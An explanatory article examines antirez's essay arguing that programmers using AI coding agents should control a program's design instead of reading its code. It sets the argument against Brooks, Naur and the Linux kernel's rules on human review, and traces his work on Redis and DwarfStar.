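# "Control the ideas, not the code": antirez's argument that programmers should stop reading AI-written code

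## The essay, its author and the terms it uses

On 13 July 2026 the Italian programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes under the name antirez, published a short essay called *Control the ideas, not the code*. It advises programmers who produce software through AI to decide and understand how their programs work, and mostly to stop reading the code itself. This goes against common practice, since programmers have long relied on reading their own and each other's code to catch faults before users do. The advice is also unexpected from antirez, who by his own account spent his career trying to write minimal software in which the human touch showed.

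### The author

antirez, born in Sicily in 1977, is best known for Redis, which he created in 2009. Redis is a database that holds its data in a computer's main memory, so that a program can store a value under a name and get it back very quickly. Web services use it for data they need all the time, such as the record of who is logged in or the standings in a game.

antirez led the Redis project for eleven years and left in June 2020. In his farewell post, *The end of the Redis adventure*, he wrote that he had never wanted to be a maintainer, the person who looks after a program and decides which changes to accept. By then, most of his attention went to checking what other developers told him about the Redis code. He said he wrote code to express himself and considered it an artifact whose usefulness was a side effect. He handed the project to two colleagues, Yossi Gottlieb and Oran Agra,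 and stayed on the company's advisory board as an "ideas" person. He said at the time that he had no plans. In *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype* (January 2026), he gave a more definite reason for leaving: he wanted to write a novel about AI and a society adapting to the automation of work. The novel came out in 2022.

In *From where I left* (2024), antirez recalled that he had not looked at the Redis source code for more than four years. He rejoined the company in December 2024. In *Welcome back to Redis, antirez*, Trollope (2024) announced him as a "Redis evangelist" who would help build the community, but he was soon writing code for the database again.

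His other current project is DwarfStar, an open-source program for running large LLMs on one's own machine instead of paying a company for access. It works with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download. The project's README, *DwarfStar*, lists DeepSeek V4 Flash as the main target and GLM 5.2 as another supported model. Both are Chinese. In *A few words on DS4* (May 2026), antirez wrote that he built the first version in a week, working roughly fourteen hours a day, and that a week would not have been enough without help from OpenAI's GPT 5.5.

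The July essay came late in a fairly quick change in antirez's views. In May 2025 he published a post titled *Human coders are still better than LLMs*. By January 2026 he thought that writing the code oneself no longer made sense for most projects, except for fun. Six months later, in the July essay, he extended this view to reading code.

### The vocabulary

antirez wrote for programmers and did not stop to explain his terms. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that has learned to predict text from a very large body of it, and that can write, explain and criticise program code as well as ordinary prose. A coding agent is an LLM that can also act on a project: it reads the files, edits them and runs commands by itself until it has finished the task. In January 2026, for example, antirez gave Claude Code, a coding agent from the company Anthropic, some Redis tests that failed only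 now and then. The agent kept running them until the failures appeared, inspected the running processes to see what had gone wrong, and fixed the bugs.

Programmers on a shared project usually propose changes to the code in a pull request (PR), which the others can discuss and the maintainers can accept or refuse. Code review means reading those changes before anyone accepts them, to find faults and judge quality. In the essay, antirez uses "review" slightly more broadly, to include a programmer reading what his own agent has just written, before any colleague sees it.

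Programmers can find faults by reading code or by running the program. A test suite is a collection of automatic checks that run parts of the software and compare the results with the correct ones. In *A new era for software testing* (June 2026), antirez gave examples from Redis. A local test stores the number 10 under the name "foo", then reads "foo" and checks that the value is 10. An integration test checks that several parts work together, for instance that the same value also arrives on a second machine supposed to hold a copy. Even a suite that runs every line of a program leaves many of the program's possible states untested.

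Quality assurance (QA) means trying out the whole program, much as a user would, to find anything slow, odd or broken that other checks missed. People have usually done this by hand, and according to antirez they mostly skipped the more tedious parts. He now gives much of this work to agents, with a written list of things to try.

### The claims, in order

A post on X prompted the essay. In it, on 12 July, antirez wrote that many programmers now have less impact than they could have, because they look at the code. antirez published the essay the next day, at 13:39 Italian time according to the blog's feed.

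The essay opens with antirez explaining his motive. He writes that programmers feel AI is changing their work completely, and that those who stop looking at code feel they are betraying their field. His answer, which he calls a "trick", is to lend them his reputation. Since nobody can say that he hides behind AI because he lacks skill, he can tell them that the field has changed and that they are not at fault. He adds that he has been writing about programming with AI since January 2024.

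The essay then gives three numbered reasons for not reading the code. The first is volume. A programmer with an LLM can generate so much code, 5,000 lines a day by antirez's figure, that nobody could be expected to review it. He sets aside the wordiness of LLM code, which he blames mostly on poor instructions, and says the volume would be too great even without it.

His next reason is that LLMs write very good code locally, within a single function, but are worse at large design ideas, although they are improving. Someone who reads function by function is therefore looking for problems where there are fewest. antirez wants programmers to tell the LLM what design they have in mind, ask from time to time exactly how a given part works, and judge whether the answer describes the right design. He considers this much faster than reading the code.

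His last reason is that reading code takes time out of an eight-hour working day that could go to what he regards as the most important part of the job. That work includes asking what the software is for and where it should go next, thinking up features and optimizations, and doing a lot of QA.

Antirez borrows the phrase about controlling ideas from Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1970s book on managing software projects. After the list, he asks why people who object to AI-written code were not horrified by the software of the decade before AI, which he says already contained an unbelievable amount of "slop", the current word for careless, low-quality output. His example is DwarfStar, where he used AI to write all the code for running two different LLMs. He insists that simply asking for an implementation would not have worked, because he had to understand the models, choose a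 design and know how to reach a given speed. He found that similar programs sometimes contained more errors, and that some slowed down badly on long texts because part of the calculation did more work than it should. He blames this on the difficulty of the domain, where new and slightly different models appear every day, rather than on the developers. He argues that in such domains careful design and testing help far more than writing the low-level code by hand or reading it. He ends by asking whether much of the resistance to AI is ideological.

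He then answers the programmer Matteo Collina, who had asked whether he checks all the AI-generated code that goes into Redis. He does, but he now finds it mostly pointless. At the time he was preparing a pull request to halve the memory used by sorted sets, a Redis structure that keeps items in order of a score. He predicted that two LLMs, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT 5.6, would find many more errors in that change than he would by reading it, including subtle race conditions, which are faults that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. He had not yet submitted the pull request when he made this prediction, and he was still revising it nine days later, according to his essay *Not just development, distribution of software may change as well*.

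If he were free to choose, antirez would spend the time that goes into reviewing code on QA, the next optimization and a new kind of document called DESIGN.md. This file would describe each of the program's data structures in ordinary language, including the ideas behind it, its design and its implementation tricks. Someone who wanted to modify sorted sets would read their description first. That would give them a mental model, which is a working understanding of how the program does what it does and why, and they could then direct a coding agent. He expects such a file to be much more useful in the future than a code review.

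The essay ends with the only doubt antirez admits to. Young programmers may lack the experience to build a mental model, and nobody knows yet whether they will need to understand closely how a given piece of code works. He believes they should still learn to write programs, but he is not sure that checking an LLM's output is the way to learn. Building something small from scratch may help them more, such as an interpreter (a program that runs other programs), a little database or a hash table (a structure for finding a value quickly by its name).

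### What the thesis covers

The title is blunter than antirez's thesis, which is that looking at the code is "suboptimal and often pointless" *if* you control the ideas of your software. This claim does not apply to programmers who don't know how their program is designed, or why, and "often" leaves room for cases where reading the code is still useful.

He also rules out vibe coding, in which a person asks an AI for a finished product and accepts the result. In a post of late January 2026, antirez had already distinguished this from what he calls automatic programming, in which a skilled person steers the design throughout. The July advice is for people doing automatic programming. *Being Linux Torvalds*, a follow-up of 25 July, makes this restriction clearer. It is addressed to expert programmers and designers and discusses projects in which they do not review every line, without suggesting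 that all projects are like this.

antirez limits his claim to "the majority of software projects", not all of them. His advice also depends on what LLMs could do by the middle of 2026, since he says reading AI-written code became mostly pointless in part with GPT 5.5, and more clearly with Fable and GPT 5.6 Sol.

antirez makes an exception for Redis, where he still reads all the AI-written code he submits. During earlier work on it, he also changed things he did not like. He says he does this out of respect for users, since many programmers will open the files and modify them by hand. He does not say that Redis needs this reading to be safe, and in the same paragraph he writes that nobody should look at this code any more, so his practice is more cautious than his opinion. He argues from his own experience with Redis and DwarfStar and offers no measurements.

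### How many people read it

Each post on antirez's blog shows a view count. A stored copy of the essay marked "1 hour ago" shows 10,751 views, while his May post on DwarfStar had 20,229 at the same mark. The mark omits minutes, so the comparison is rough, but the essay seems to have started more slowly than the DwarfStar post and faster than the Torvalds follow-up. The other counts were recorded longer after publication, including one for his May post about building a new Redis data type, in which he described reading all of the code line by line.

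| Post (2026) | Views | Age when counted |
|---|---|---|
| *Control the ideas, not the code* (July) | 10,751 | 1 hour |
| *A few words on DS4* (May) | 20,229 | 1 hour |
| *Being Linux Torvalds* (July) | 5,813 | 8 hours |
| *A new era for software testing* (June) | 41,066 | 4 days |
| *Redis array type* (May) | 139,966 | 12 days |
| *Automatic programming* (January) | 116,233 | 20 days |
| *Not just development, distribution of software may change as well* (July) | 44,084 | 46 days |
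| *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype* (January) | 536,743 | 118 days |

The January post on anti-AI hype has by far the highest count. No later count for the July essay has turned up. The blog's front page still listed the essay on 2 December 2026, but without a count.

Web and news searches turn up no large public discussion of the essay. Two hours after publication, a copy of it on the link-sharing site Bubbles had no votes or comments. The only direct challenge antirez mentions is a question Collina asked in reply to the post on X, not the essay. Most objections to his argument therefore have to come from the wider debate over AI-written code, from people who were not replying to him.

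## What it means to control the ideas of a program

antirez does not define "controlling the ideas" in his essay, but his examples make the meaning fairly clear. Programmers control the ideas of a program if they know what it is for, what it does for its users, how it holds its data and which techniques make it fast. An LLM may have proposed part of the design, but the programmers have understood it and agreed to it. They can explain why the program works as it does, and they can tell whether a proposed change fits. They may never have looked inside a particular function.

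This leaves it unclear where the ideas stop and the code begins, and whether anyone can control a program's ideas without reading the code. Fred Brooks and Peter Naur addressed versions of both questions decades before LLMs.

### Brooks and conceptual integrity

Brooks managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers in the early 1960s and drew on the experience to write *The Mythical Man-Month*, published in 1975, as Fowler (2026) recalls in *Mythical Man Month*. The phrase antirez borrows from the book is a close paraphrase of Brooks, who wrote in the chapter *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design* that "someone must control the concepts".

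Brooks wanted this control because it gives a system conceptual integrity, his term for a design that reflects one coherent set of ideas. He compared programs to cathedrals. Most European cathedrals mix styles because later builders tried to improve on earlier ones, but at Reims eight generations of builders each gave up some of their own ideas to keep the design whole. Brooks thought most programs were even less unified than the mixed cathedrals. He preferred to leave out a good feature if it did not fit, because he believed that a unified design makes a system easy to use. He concluded that the design must come from one mind or from very few minds in agreement.

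Because a large system still needs many people, Brooks recommended separating architecture from implementation, so that a few people decide what the system will be and many others build it. He learned this when IBM was planning the operating system OS/360. The manager of ten architects told him they needed ten months to write the specifications, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of 150 implementers offered to have his people write them on time, since they would otherwise sit idle. Brooks gave the job to the 150, who also finished three months late and did worse work. He estimated that the lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging. His evidence is his own experience on a few IBM projects, and he admits that other factors contributed to the OS/360 decision. In a later summary of the book's propositions, which Ballew (2021) reproduces in *The Mythical Man-Month*,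 Brooks added that the separation helps small projects too, which makes it relevant to antirez, who often works alone.

However, antirez asks programmers to control much that Brooks excluded from the architect's job. Brooks used "architecture" to mean the complete specification of what the user sees, in effect the manual. A clock's architecture is its face, hands and winding knob, but not the mechanism inside the case. In a program, Brooks left the table structures and algorithms to the implementers. Those are what antirez wants to describe in his DESIGN.md file, and he would say that a programmer who did not know them had lost control.

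Brooks also wrote that implementation is as creative as architecture, and that the ratio of a product's performance to its cost depends most heavily on the implementer. His architects could leave the implementation alone because other people understood it. The chapter supports putting one mind in charge of the design, but it doesn't support a project in which nobody knows the implementation.

Brooks's later essay, *No Silver Bullet* (1986), fits antirez's argument better. It divides software work into essential tasks, shaping the complex conceptual structures that make up a program, and accidental tasks, expressing those structures in a programming language and fitting them to a machine. Brooks believed that the hard part was specifying, designing and testing the conceptual structure, and that syntax errors were "fuzz" compared with conceptual errors. An LLM that writes good code takes over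 most of the accidental work and leaves people with the essential part, which is roughly what antirez reports. But Brooks also described the conceptual structure as "highly precise and richly detailed", so someone with only a general notion of how a program works would not control that structure in Brooks's sense.

According to Haldar's *Gabriel vs Brooks*, the computer scientist Richard Gabriel thought Brooks's picture of the single designer gave too much credit to heroic individuals and too little to "sometimes hidden co-authors". An LLM is a co-author of this kind because it makes the choices a prompt leaves open, so an idea can enter the program without anyone having decided on it. Programmers who want to control the ideas therefore have to find out which ones they did not supply. This is one reason for antirez's habit of asking the agent how a given part works.

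### Naur and the theory behind a program

Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, placed even less weight on the program text. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up as they work, and that code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, using the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. In this sense, people who have a theory of something can do it well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

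Naur argued that a programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how each part of its text relates to the real-world activity the program supports, say why each part is as it is, and respond constructively to requests for the program to do something new. He thought this last ability depends on seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and that no set of rules could capture this kind of judgement.

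His main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a machine can run. Group A had written one that worked well, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the full annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and access to group A for advice. Yet in several important cases it proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler's structure and discussed at length in the documentation. Members of group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of unrelated additions had made it useless.

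Part of this story supports antirez's argument. Group B had the code but still lacked the theory, so reading a program is not enough to understand it. Group A protected the design by judging group B's proposals for how to make the extensions, much as antirez wants programmers to judge an agent's account of its design. But group A could do this because its members had written the compiler. Naur does not describe anyone who learned to judge a program this way without having written or read its code.

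His other example, a monitoring system that a manufacturer sold for factories, supports the same point. Each installation had about 200,000 lines of code. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years and had a thorough theory of the program, but they still consulted the annotated code when something broke. They relied almost entirely on that code and their own knowledge, and could not think of any other document that would help them.

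Naur's first two signs concern "each part" of the program, so by that standard a programmer who follows antirez's advice does not have the full theory. Naur wrote that a theory includes more than general principles. In his example, someone who has Newton's theory of mechanics must know the laws and also see how they apply to pendulums and planets. A programmer who knows that a database uses a certain structure, but not how the code uses it, is closer to knowing only the laws. antirez's programmers could still show the third sign, at least for changes large enough to affect the design, so they would have part of the theory, and it might be the more valuable part.

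Programmers do not need a model of how every program works. Embedded Artistry's *Programming as Theory Building*, a commentary on the paper, points out that programmers use many libraries without any model of their inner workings, because they do not maintain those libraries. People who publish AI-written software under their own names do have to maintain it, so this exception does not apply to them.

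Naur's paper is also relevant to DESIGN.md. He held that a program's theory cannot be written down, that newcomers can acquire it only by working closely with people who already have it, and that rebuilding it from documents alone is "strictly impossible". antirez is more hopeful. In his account, someone who reads the description of sorted sets then owns the ideas.

Such a description might have to be long. Paul McKenney, a developer of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, was quoted on this in LWN's *Quotes of the week*. He noted that a colleague's book on the design of the kernel's memory management runs to about 1,300 pages for some 200,000 lines of code, or about 150 lines a page. At that rate, the 5,000 lines a day that antirez mentions would need some 33 new pages daily. This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because few programs are as intricate as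 a kernel and antirez has something shorter in mind. McKenney concluded that comments in the code could not give a newcomer quick understanding, and that active help from software such as an LLM would have to be part of any solution. antirez's arrangement includes a written description and active help, since the programmer reads the file and then questions an agent that can read all the code. Naur did not consider a newcomer who could ask questions about the program's text and get answers.

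### Vibe coding, automatic programming and specifications

Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory broke up. The program may keep running, but nobody can change it intelligently. A vibe-coded program starts out in this condition.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. He described accepting every change the AI made without reading it, pasting error messages back without comment, and forgetting that the code existed. He thought this was fine for throwaway weekend projects. People soon used the term for almost any programming with AI, even when someone checked every line.

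Karpathy's description of vibe coding depends largely on not reading the code, so antirez's advice comes close to fitting it. antirez's own test is whether the programmer takes part in the design. In automatic programming, the programmer follows a vision that antirez calls "multi-level", because it can concern anything from the overall approach to how the AI should write a certain function. A programmer could therefore do automatic programming without reading any code, but reading every line would not be enough if they did not choose or understand the design.

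Several people disputed the distinction in January in a Hacker News discussion titled *Automatic Programming* (dvrp, 2026). One commenter called it a false dichotomy and said that a single project can contain every shade between the two. Another pointed out that even the laziest prompt carries some of its writer's intention. They are right that the difference is one of degree, but the distinction is still useful when applied to parts of a program rather than to whole projects or people. A skilled programmer who stops asking how one component works is vibe coding that component, perhaps without noticing.

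The name "automatic programming" is much older than LLMs. In the 1950s, as another commenter in that discussion recalled, it referred to compilers, which spared people from writing machine instructions by hand. By 1986 it meant generating a program from a statement of the problem. *En relisant No Silver Bullet*, a post on a French Linux site, quotes Brooks citing the computer scientist David Parnas, who said the term had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than was then available. *Essence and accident in language model-assisted coding* (Graham, 2025) applies the remark to people who write detailed specifications for LLMs. The comparison is imperfect, because a compiler follows fixed rules, while an LLM has to infer what an English sentence leaves out.

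Programmers can leave less to guesswork by writing the full specification in advance. A programmer with more than thirty years' experience described this method in the Hacker News discussion. He spends hours on the requirements and has two LLMs criticise them over seven or eight rounds. He then has a detailed implementation plan criticised in the same way and reviews it himself. After that, the agent usually writes the code in about twenty minutes, and he says he has delivered major features that needed no changes in acceptance testing.

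antirez also writes specifications, but he does not expect them to settle everything. In February 2026, antirez had Claude Code write an emulator for the Z80, an old processor, which means a program that imitates the chip so that software written for it can run on a modern machine. He supplied a specification and technical documentation and then gave no guidance at all. In less than half an hour the agent produced 1,200 lines of code that passed the most demanding standard tests. For the next step, an emulator of the ZX Spectrum home computer, he wrote much more extensive design notes. This time the agent got the timing wrong when it tried to imitate loading a program from cassette. antirez told it to reorganise two named functions so that the emulator could advance in smaller steps, and a few minutes later the loading worked.

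The longer specification had not prevented the mistake, because the problem appeared only once the program existed. Similarly, antirez spent a month specifying a data type for Redis, then found while implementing it that he had chosen the wrong internal structure. A programmer therefore has to keep controlling the ideas for as long as the program keeps changing. In the Spectrum case, antirez also had to know two functions by name and what each did, which is already quite close to the code.

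### Where an idea ends and code begins

The choice of data structures for a Redis sorted set is something antirez would readily call an idea. A game might use a sorted set to rank its players, so Redis has to find one player's score quickly and also list the players in order. For large sets it keeps both a hash table, which finds the score that belongs to a name, and a skip list, which holds the items in order with shortcuts that let a search jump over most of them. A programmer can weigh the speed of this design against the extra memory it takes without seeing any code. Brooks would have called the choice implementation, because the user's commands give the same answers whichever structures Redis uses. A change that only saves memory, such as the one antirez was preparing in July, leaves Brooks's architecture untouched but alters what antirez regards as the central idea.

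An off-by-one error seems to be at the other extreme. A program should return the ten best players, but the code stops one item early and returns nine. The design is sound, so a description of it would not reveal the fault, but a simple test that counts the results would. Yet the design can be involved even here. In Redis, positions 0 to 9 of a sorted set are ten items because the range includes both ends, while in the programming language Python, a range from 0 to 9 leaves out the 9 and contains nine numbers. Somebody has to decide which convention a program follows before anyone can say whether the code is wrong.

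Small faults can also add up to a serious one. In April 2026, antirez discussed a security bug in the operating system OpenBSD, in the code for SACK, a feature that lets one computer tell another which parts of a transmission have arrived. The code failed to check where a range began, which was harmless in theory. But a number could also overflow, meaning it became too large for its storage and turned into a wrong value, and one branch of the code could run without data that the programmers assumed would always be there. According to antirez, weaker LLMs reported some of these faults without understanding how they combined. Someone who knew the design of SACK perfectly could have missed this bug, and so could someone who read the code one function at a time, the kind of reading antirez considers least useful.

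A race condition can be a fault in either the idea or the code. Suppose a counter stands at 10 and two parts of a program each try to add 1. If both read 10 before either writes its result, both write 11, and one addition is lost. A designer can prevent this with a rule that only one part may use the counter at a time. Redis gets much the same protection by running its commands one after another. The idea is at fault if nobody thought of such a rule, and the code is at fault if the rule exists but one function breaks it. An agent may describe the rule correctly and still have overlooked that function, so a correct description doesn't show that the code follows the rule.

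antirez's own example from programs like DwarfStar is the most awkward for his thesis. Attention is the step in which an LLM computes how much each earlier piece of a text should count towards the next one. On a long text this takes a lot of work, so some models use an index: a cheaper calculation first selects the pieces most likely to matter, and the full calculation then covers only those. Imagine that the index selects 2,000 pieces out of 100,000. A faulty program might run the full calculation on all 100,000 and then discard the results it does not need. It would produce the same text as a correct program, but would do fifty times as much work in this step.

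The idea here is sound, and everyone involved may understand it. Tests of the output pass. An agent summarising the design could truthfully report that the program selects the relevant pieces and uses only those, since the other results never affect the answer. The only symptom is that the program becomes too slow as texts get longer. antirez reports faults of this sort in other people's software, though he does not say in the essay whether he found them by timing the programs, reading their code or asking an LLM.

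A programmer could catch the fault without reading the code, but only by knowing fairly exactly how much computation the design should need. Someone who knows that the full calculation should stop growing after 2,000 pieces can time the program on longer and longer texts and see that something is wrong, while someone who knows only that the model "uses an index" has no reason to look. Controlling the ideas therefore has to include knowing what they imply for the program's behaviour, speed and memory use, and checking that the program matches. antirez leaves most of that checking to tests, QA and other LLMs.

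### The comparison with Linus Torvalds

Twelve days after the essay, antirez argued that programmers who do not review every line should take the role that Linus Torvalds has in Linux. Torvalds created the Linux kernel and still leads its development. AI agents would take the place of the maintainers who look after the kernel's parts.

Antirez thinks writing a kernel is a less rare achievement than people assume. He guesses that one person in a thousand, or in ten thousand, could do it, and mentions the many hobby kernels that appear online. He therefore argues that what really sets Torvalds apart is what he did later. This is plausible, but it leaves out how Torvalds learned to judge other people's kernel code. By antirez's own account, Torvalds studied the source code of Minix, an earlier system, and then wrote a kernel himself, so he had read and written a great deal of code before he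 was in a position to stop.

antirez's next premise is that Torvalds almost completely stopped writing code early on, and that he mostly does not read patches (proposed changes) line by line. Instead he talks to the maintainers and decides which directions the kernel should take. This is broadly accurate. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, more than 9,500 patches went into version 2.6.38, and Torvalds directly chose only 112 of them. He sometimes looks closely at what maintainers send him, but as a rule he trusts them not to send bad patches.

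Even Torvalds, antirez's model of someone who controls the ideas, reads code when two sets of changes affect the same lines and have to be combined. He tries to do this himself. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer quoted by LWN, called such work "the epitome of understanding code", because it requires knowing what both sides were trying to achieve. Torvalds finds it easy in C, the kernel's main language. In Rust, which he knows less well, he makes his own attempt and then compares it with a version that other developers have prepared.

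The comparison's weakest premise is that agents can stand in for the maintainers. Torvalds can leave most patches unread because people who know the code have already read them. Before a patch reaches him, developers usually discuss it on a public mailing list, and the maintainer of the relevant part decides whether to accept it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Feature and driver maintainers* requires the maintainer of a driver, the code that operates a particular device, to review every patch that touches only that driver, however trivial. Maintainers must also make sure that severe faults in their code are fixed promptly. The rules require them to be human because "trust and understanding are the foundation of kernel maintenance". The rules also treat it as a warning sign if a proposed maintainer wrote none of the code, and add that managers almost never make good maintainers.

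An agent can supply some of this. It can read every line of a change and review another agent's work, and it can repair faults, usually much faster than a person. But it lacks a maintainer's years of familiarity with one piece of code, so antirez has to make up for this with written notes. In the Z80 project, he told the agent to keep a log of its progress and to reread its instructions whenever it had to compress its record of the session.

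An agent cannot take responsibility for the code it writes. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a contributor certifies the right to submit a patch. It requires the person who submits AI-generated code to review all of it and take full responsibility. These rules took effect with Linux 7.0, after a 2025 summit at which maintainers treated human accountability as non-negotiable, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The developers have kept the rules even though the kernel has lately been receiving about 20% more changes per release, according to Torvalds in Brockmeier's *Dirk and Linus discuss AI and kernel development* (2026).

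The rules don't stem from hostility to AI. In a message that Willison (2026) reproduced three days after antirez's essay, Torvalds called AI "clearly" useful and told developers who could not accept its use in Linux that they were free to leave. LWN reported that Levin reviewed and submitted a patch that an LLM had written in full, including its description, and that it was accepted. In Linux, then, someone who works with an agent has the role of a contributor, who must read the agent's code before passing it on, while Torvalds is at least one level above contributors.

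antirez accepts the responsibility. In his January post on automatic programming he wrote that the code he generates is his own, and he does not suggest that anyone should blame the agent. He differs from the kernel developers in thinking that a person can answer for code that no human has read.

Whether that is reasonable depends on how far the agent deserves to be trusted, and the programmer Lalit Maganti disputes the comparison on this point. His direct reply, *AI agents are not subsystem maintainers*, argues that Torvalds's maintainers earned his trust by repeatedly showing good judgement. Maganti gave LLMs similar chances in fields he knows well and regretted it each time, because he disliked too many of their decisions. Tests did not help him, since they cannot show that an agent has chosen the wrong abstraction or that the code will be hard to change in three years. He finds it less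 work to stay involved while the design takes shape than to discover at the end that many plausible small decisions have produced the wrong system.

antirez would agree with much of this, since he too wants the programmer involved in the design from beginning to end. An agent's explanation might well reveal a wrong abstraction to someone who asks the right question. It is less likely to reveal code that will be hard to change, because that often depends on details nobody would think to mention. Maganti concludes that he still has to own the code, and that the agent is only carrying out his decisions. antirez has a track record of a sort to set against this, as he came to consider reading mostly pointless only after working with several generations of models. But a new model replaces the old one every few months, and part of that record has to be built again.

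antirez's answer to the differences between agents and people is that agents are easier to direct. Unless a programmer runs a lot of them in parallel, he compares the work to leading a team of one, two or three very fast people. They respond almost at once, the leader has to switch between tasks less often, and there are no difficult personalities to manage. This is a fair point about coordination, which takes up much of the effort in a project like Linux. It does not make the agents' judgement any better. Speed does, however, weaken Maganti's argument about cost, because a programmer who finds a bad decision late can have an agent redo the work in hours where a team might have needed weeks. That only helps if the programmer finds the bad decision.

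## How antirez applied the advice to Redis and DwarfStar

antirez offers his own work as the main evidence for his advice, but he handled his two projects differently. He read the core code of a new Redis data type, the array, line by line before he submitted it. He built DwarfStar mostly without looking at the code. Both projects date from the first half of 2026, when his opinion of LLMs was changing fast.

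### From disposable scripts to agents

In January 2024, antirez let an LLM write a whole program only if he more or less meant to throw it away, like the script that calculated average prices for his Airbnb apartments. In C, the language of Redis, he used LLMs mainly as a handier form of documentation, because they almost always failed at anything harder. As a test, he asked GPT-4 for a Bloom filter, a compact structure that records which items it has seen by setting a few bits for each, with a different hash function choosing each bit. GPT-4's program included a formula that gave four as the number of hash functions, but it used only two. When antirez asked separately for one function that could produce many different hashes, GPT-4 wrote an acceptable one. It could write the function but had missed how the whole design needed it. This is close to the second reason antirez gave in July 2026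 for not reading code.

Around the same time, he was trying to understand GGUF, a file format for storing LLMs. GPT-4's explanation was useless, so he worked out the format with pen and paper by reading the source code of llama.cpp, a program for running LLMs locally. Two years later, AI wrote the code for him for DwarfStar, which uses GGUF files.

By May 2025 he used LLMs routinely but thought they were far behind people. His example came from vector sets, a Redis type that finds similar items by following links between them. Every link has to run both ways. If a damaged file contains a link from A to B but none from B to A, deleting B leaves A pointing at memory that Redis has already freed. antirez first checked each link directly, which raised the loading time for 20 million vectors from 45 seconds to about 90. The best suggestion from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's model, was to sort the links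 so they would be quicker to search. antirez thought of turning each link into a number that is the same from either end, and combining all the numbers with XOR, an operation in which a value that occurs twice cancels itself out. If the total is zero, every link should have its partner. Gemini warned that similar numbers might cancel by accident, so he scrambled them with a secret random value before combining them. He later put the scheme into Redis. Another programmer could judge his idea from this description without seeing any code.

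In July 2025, antirez told programmers to avoid coding agents and instead copy code by hand between their terminal and the LLM's web page, so that they would follow every step and keep a strong understanding of all the code. He warned that LLMs left alone with a difficult task produced fragile programs that were larger than necessary. Willison (2025) highlighted this warning when he linked to the post. antirez also promised to be the first to switch to agents once they did superb work.

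On 20 December 2025, antirez still used LLMs only through their web pages, but he soon kept the promise. On 11 January 2026, he reported that Claude Code had finished several jobs for him in a few hours. For one job, he gave it the design document for changes he had already made to Redis streams, a data type that stores a log of events, and it reproduced his work in about twenty minutes. He still inspected the code from time to time to guide the agent.

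### The Redis array

antirez began the array in the first days of January 2026 and submitted it four months later. The type stores values at numbered positions. Ferreira (2026), in *Diving deep into Redis’s new array data type*, gives the example of a network switch, where port 47 is always port 47 even if most of the ports around it are empty. An older Redis type, the list, has to walk through its items to reach a given position, while the array can go there almost directly. It also spends very little memory on the gaps.

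antirez spent the whole first month on a specification. It explained why Redis needed the type, which C structures would hold the data, and exactly how the array should keep its place when a program uses it as a log of fixed size. After several days of writing by hand, he brought in Opus, a model from Anthropic, and later OpenAI's GPT 5.3. He argued with them about which compromises were right and which parts of the design were too elaborate.

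In the second month, an agent began writing the implementation and antirez constantly reviewed the code. Then he realised he had chosen the wrong internal structure. He wanted users to be able to store a value at position 293,842,948,324 without Redis reserving a huge amount of memory, and the design in the specification could not do that.

In Ferreira's account of the finished type, Redis divides the positions into slices of 4,096 and creates a slice only when it has something to store there. A directory holds an 8-byte pointer for every slice, including those that do not exist yet. The directory takes almost no memory for small arrays, but one that reached position 293,842,948,324 would need about 72 million pointers, or some 574 megabytes, even if the array contained only one word.

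In the new design, once an array passes position 8,388,607, Redis builds a higher directory that lists only the blocks in use, each with room for 2,048 pointers. Storing one word at the distant position now takes one block of about 16 kilobytes, plus a little for the slice and the higher directory. Searches also stay fast because Redis can skip the empty regions. antirez says he might have compromised on the design if he hadn't had AI to do the work.

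This was a serious mistake in an idea, because good code could not have fixed the first structure. antirez explains the mistake in terms of what he wanted users to be able to do. He was reading the code at the time but does not say he noticed the mistake there, so we cannot tell from his account whether reading it helped.

The array worked, and AI had helped antirez write a very large set of tests for it. He still read all the code line by line, because he thought code could appear to work and be far from optimal. Of all his steps, this one fits his later advice least well. He found many small inefficiencies and "design errors", and rewrote many modules, partly by hand and partly with AI.

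By then he had spent a month specifying the type and had redesigned its structure. Few programmers will ever control a program's ideas more fully, yet he still found design errors when he read the code after the tests had passed. He doesn't describe the errors. Some may have been inefficiencies that he could also have found with a timing test or by asking an agent the right question, and others may have been matters of taste.

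In the third month he stress-tested the array in many ways. He does not mention finding any faults, only that he began to trust the code. He got more from trying out possible uses. When he started storing text files in arrays, one line per position, he saw that he could keep the instructions for his own coding agents there. This required a way to search the lines, so he added a command called ARGREP.

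antirez wanted ARGREP to accept regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns in text. He chose an existing library called TRE because no pattern could make it run out of control, but it was very slow at finding any one of several words, such as "foo", "bar" or "zap". Ferreira points out that people who monitor logs search this way, for instance for lines that contain "ERR", "WARN" or "FATAL". With GPT's help, antirez made these searches faster in TRE and fixed a few potential security problems.

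He could not have learned from reading the array's code that a command was missing, which supports his argument that programmers should spend more time on what their software is for. But he did find inefficiencies and design errors by reading the code, and he reports nothing similar from the testing or the trial uses.

The finished proposal changed about 22,000 lines, but most of these were tests, command descriptions and the TRE library. The core came to fewer than 5,000: roughly 2,000 each for the data structure and the commands, and about 500 for saving and restoring the data. By antirez's count, the two main files, which he says he reviewed in full, had 4,075 lines, or about 33 a day over the four months. At that pace he had plenty of time to read them, so the array is a poor example of the flood of code he complained about in July.

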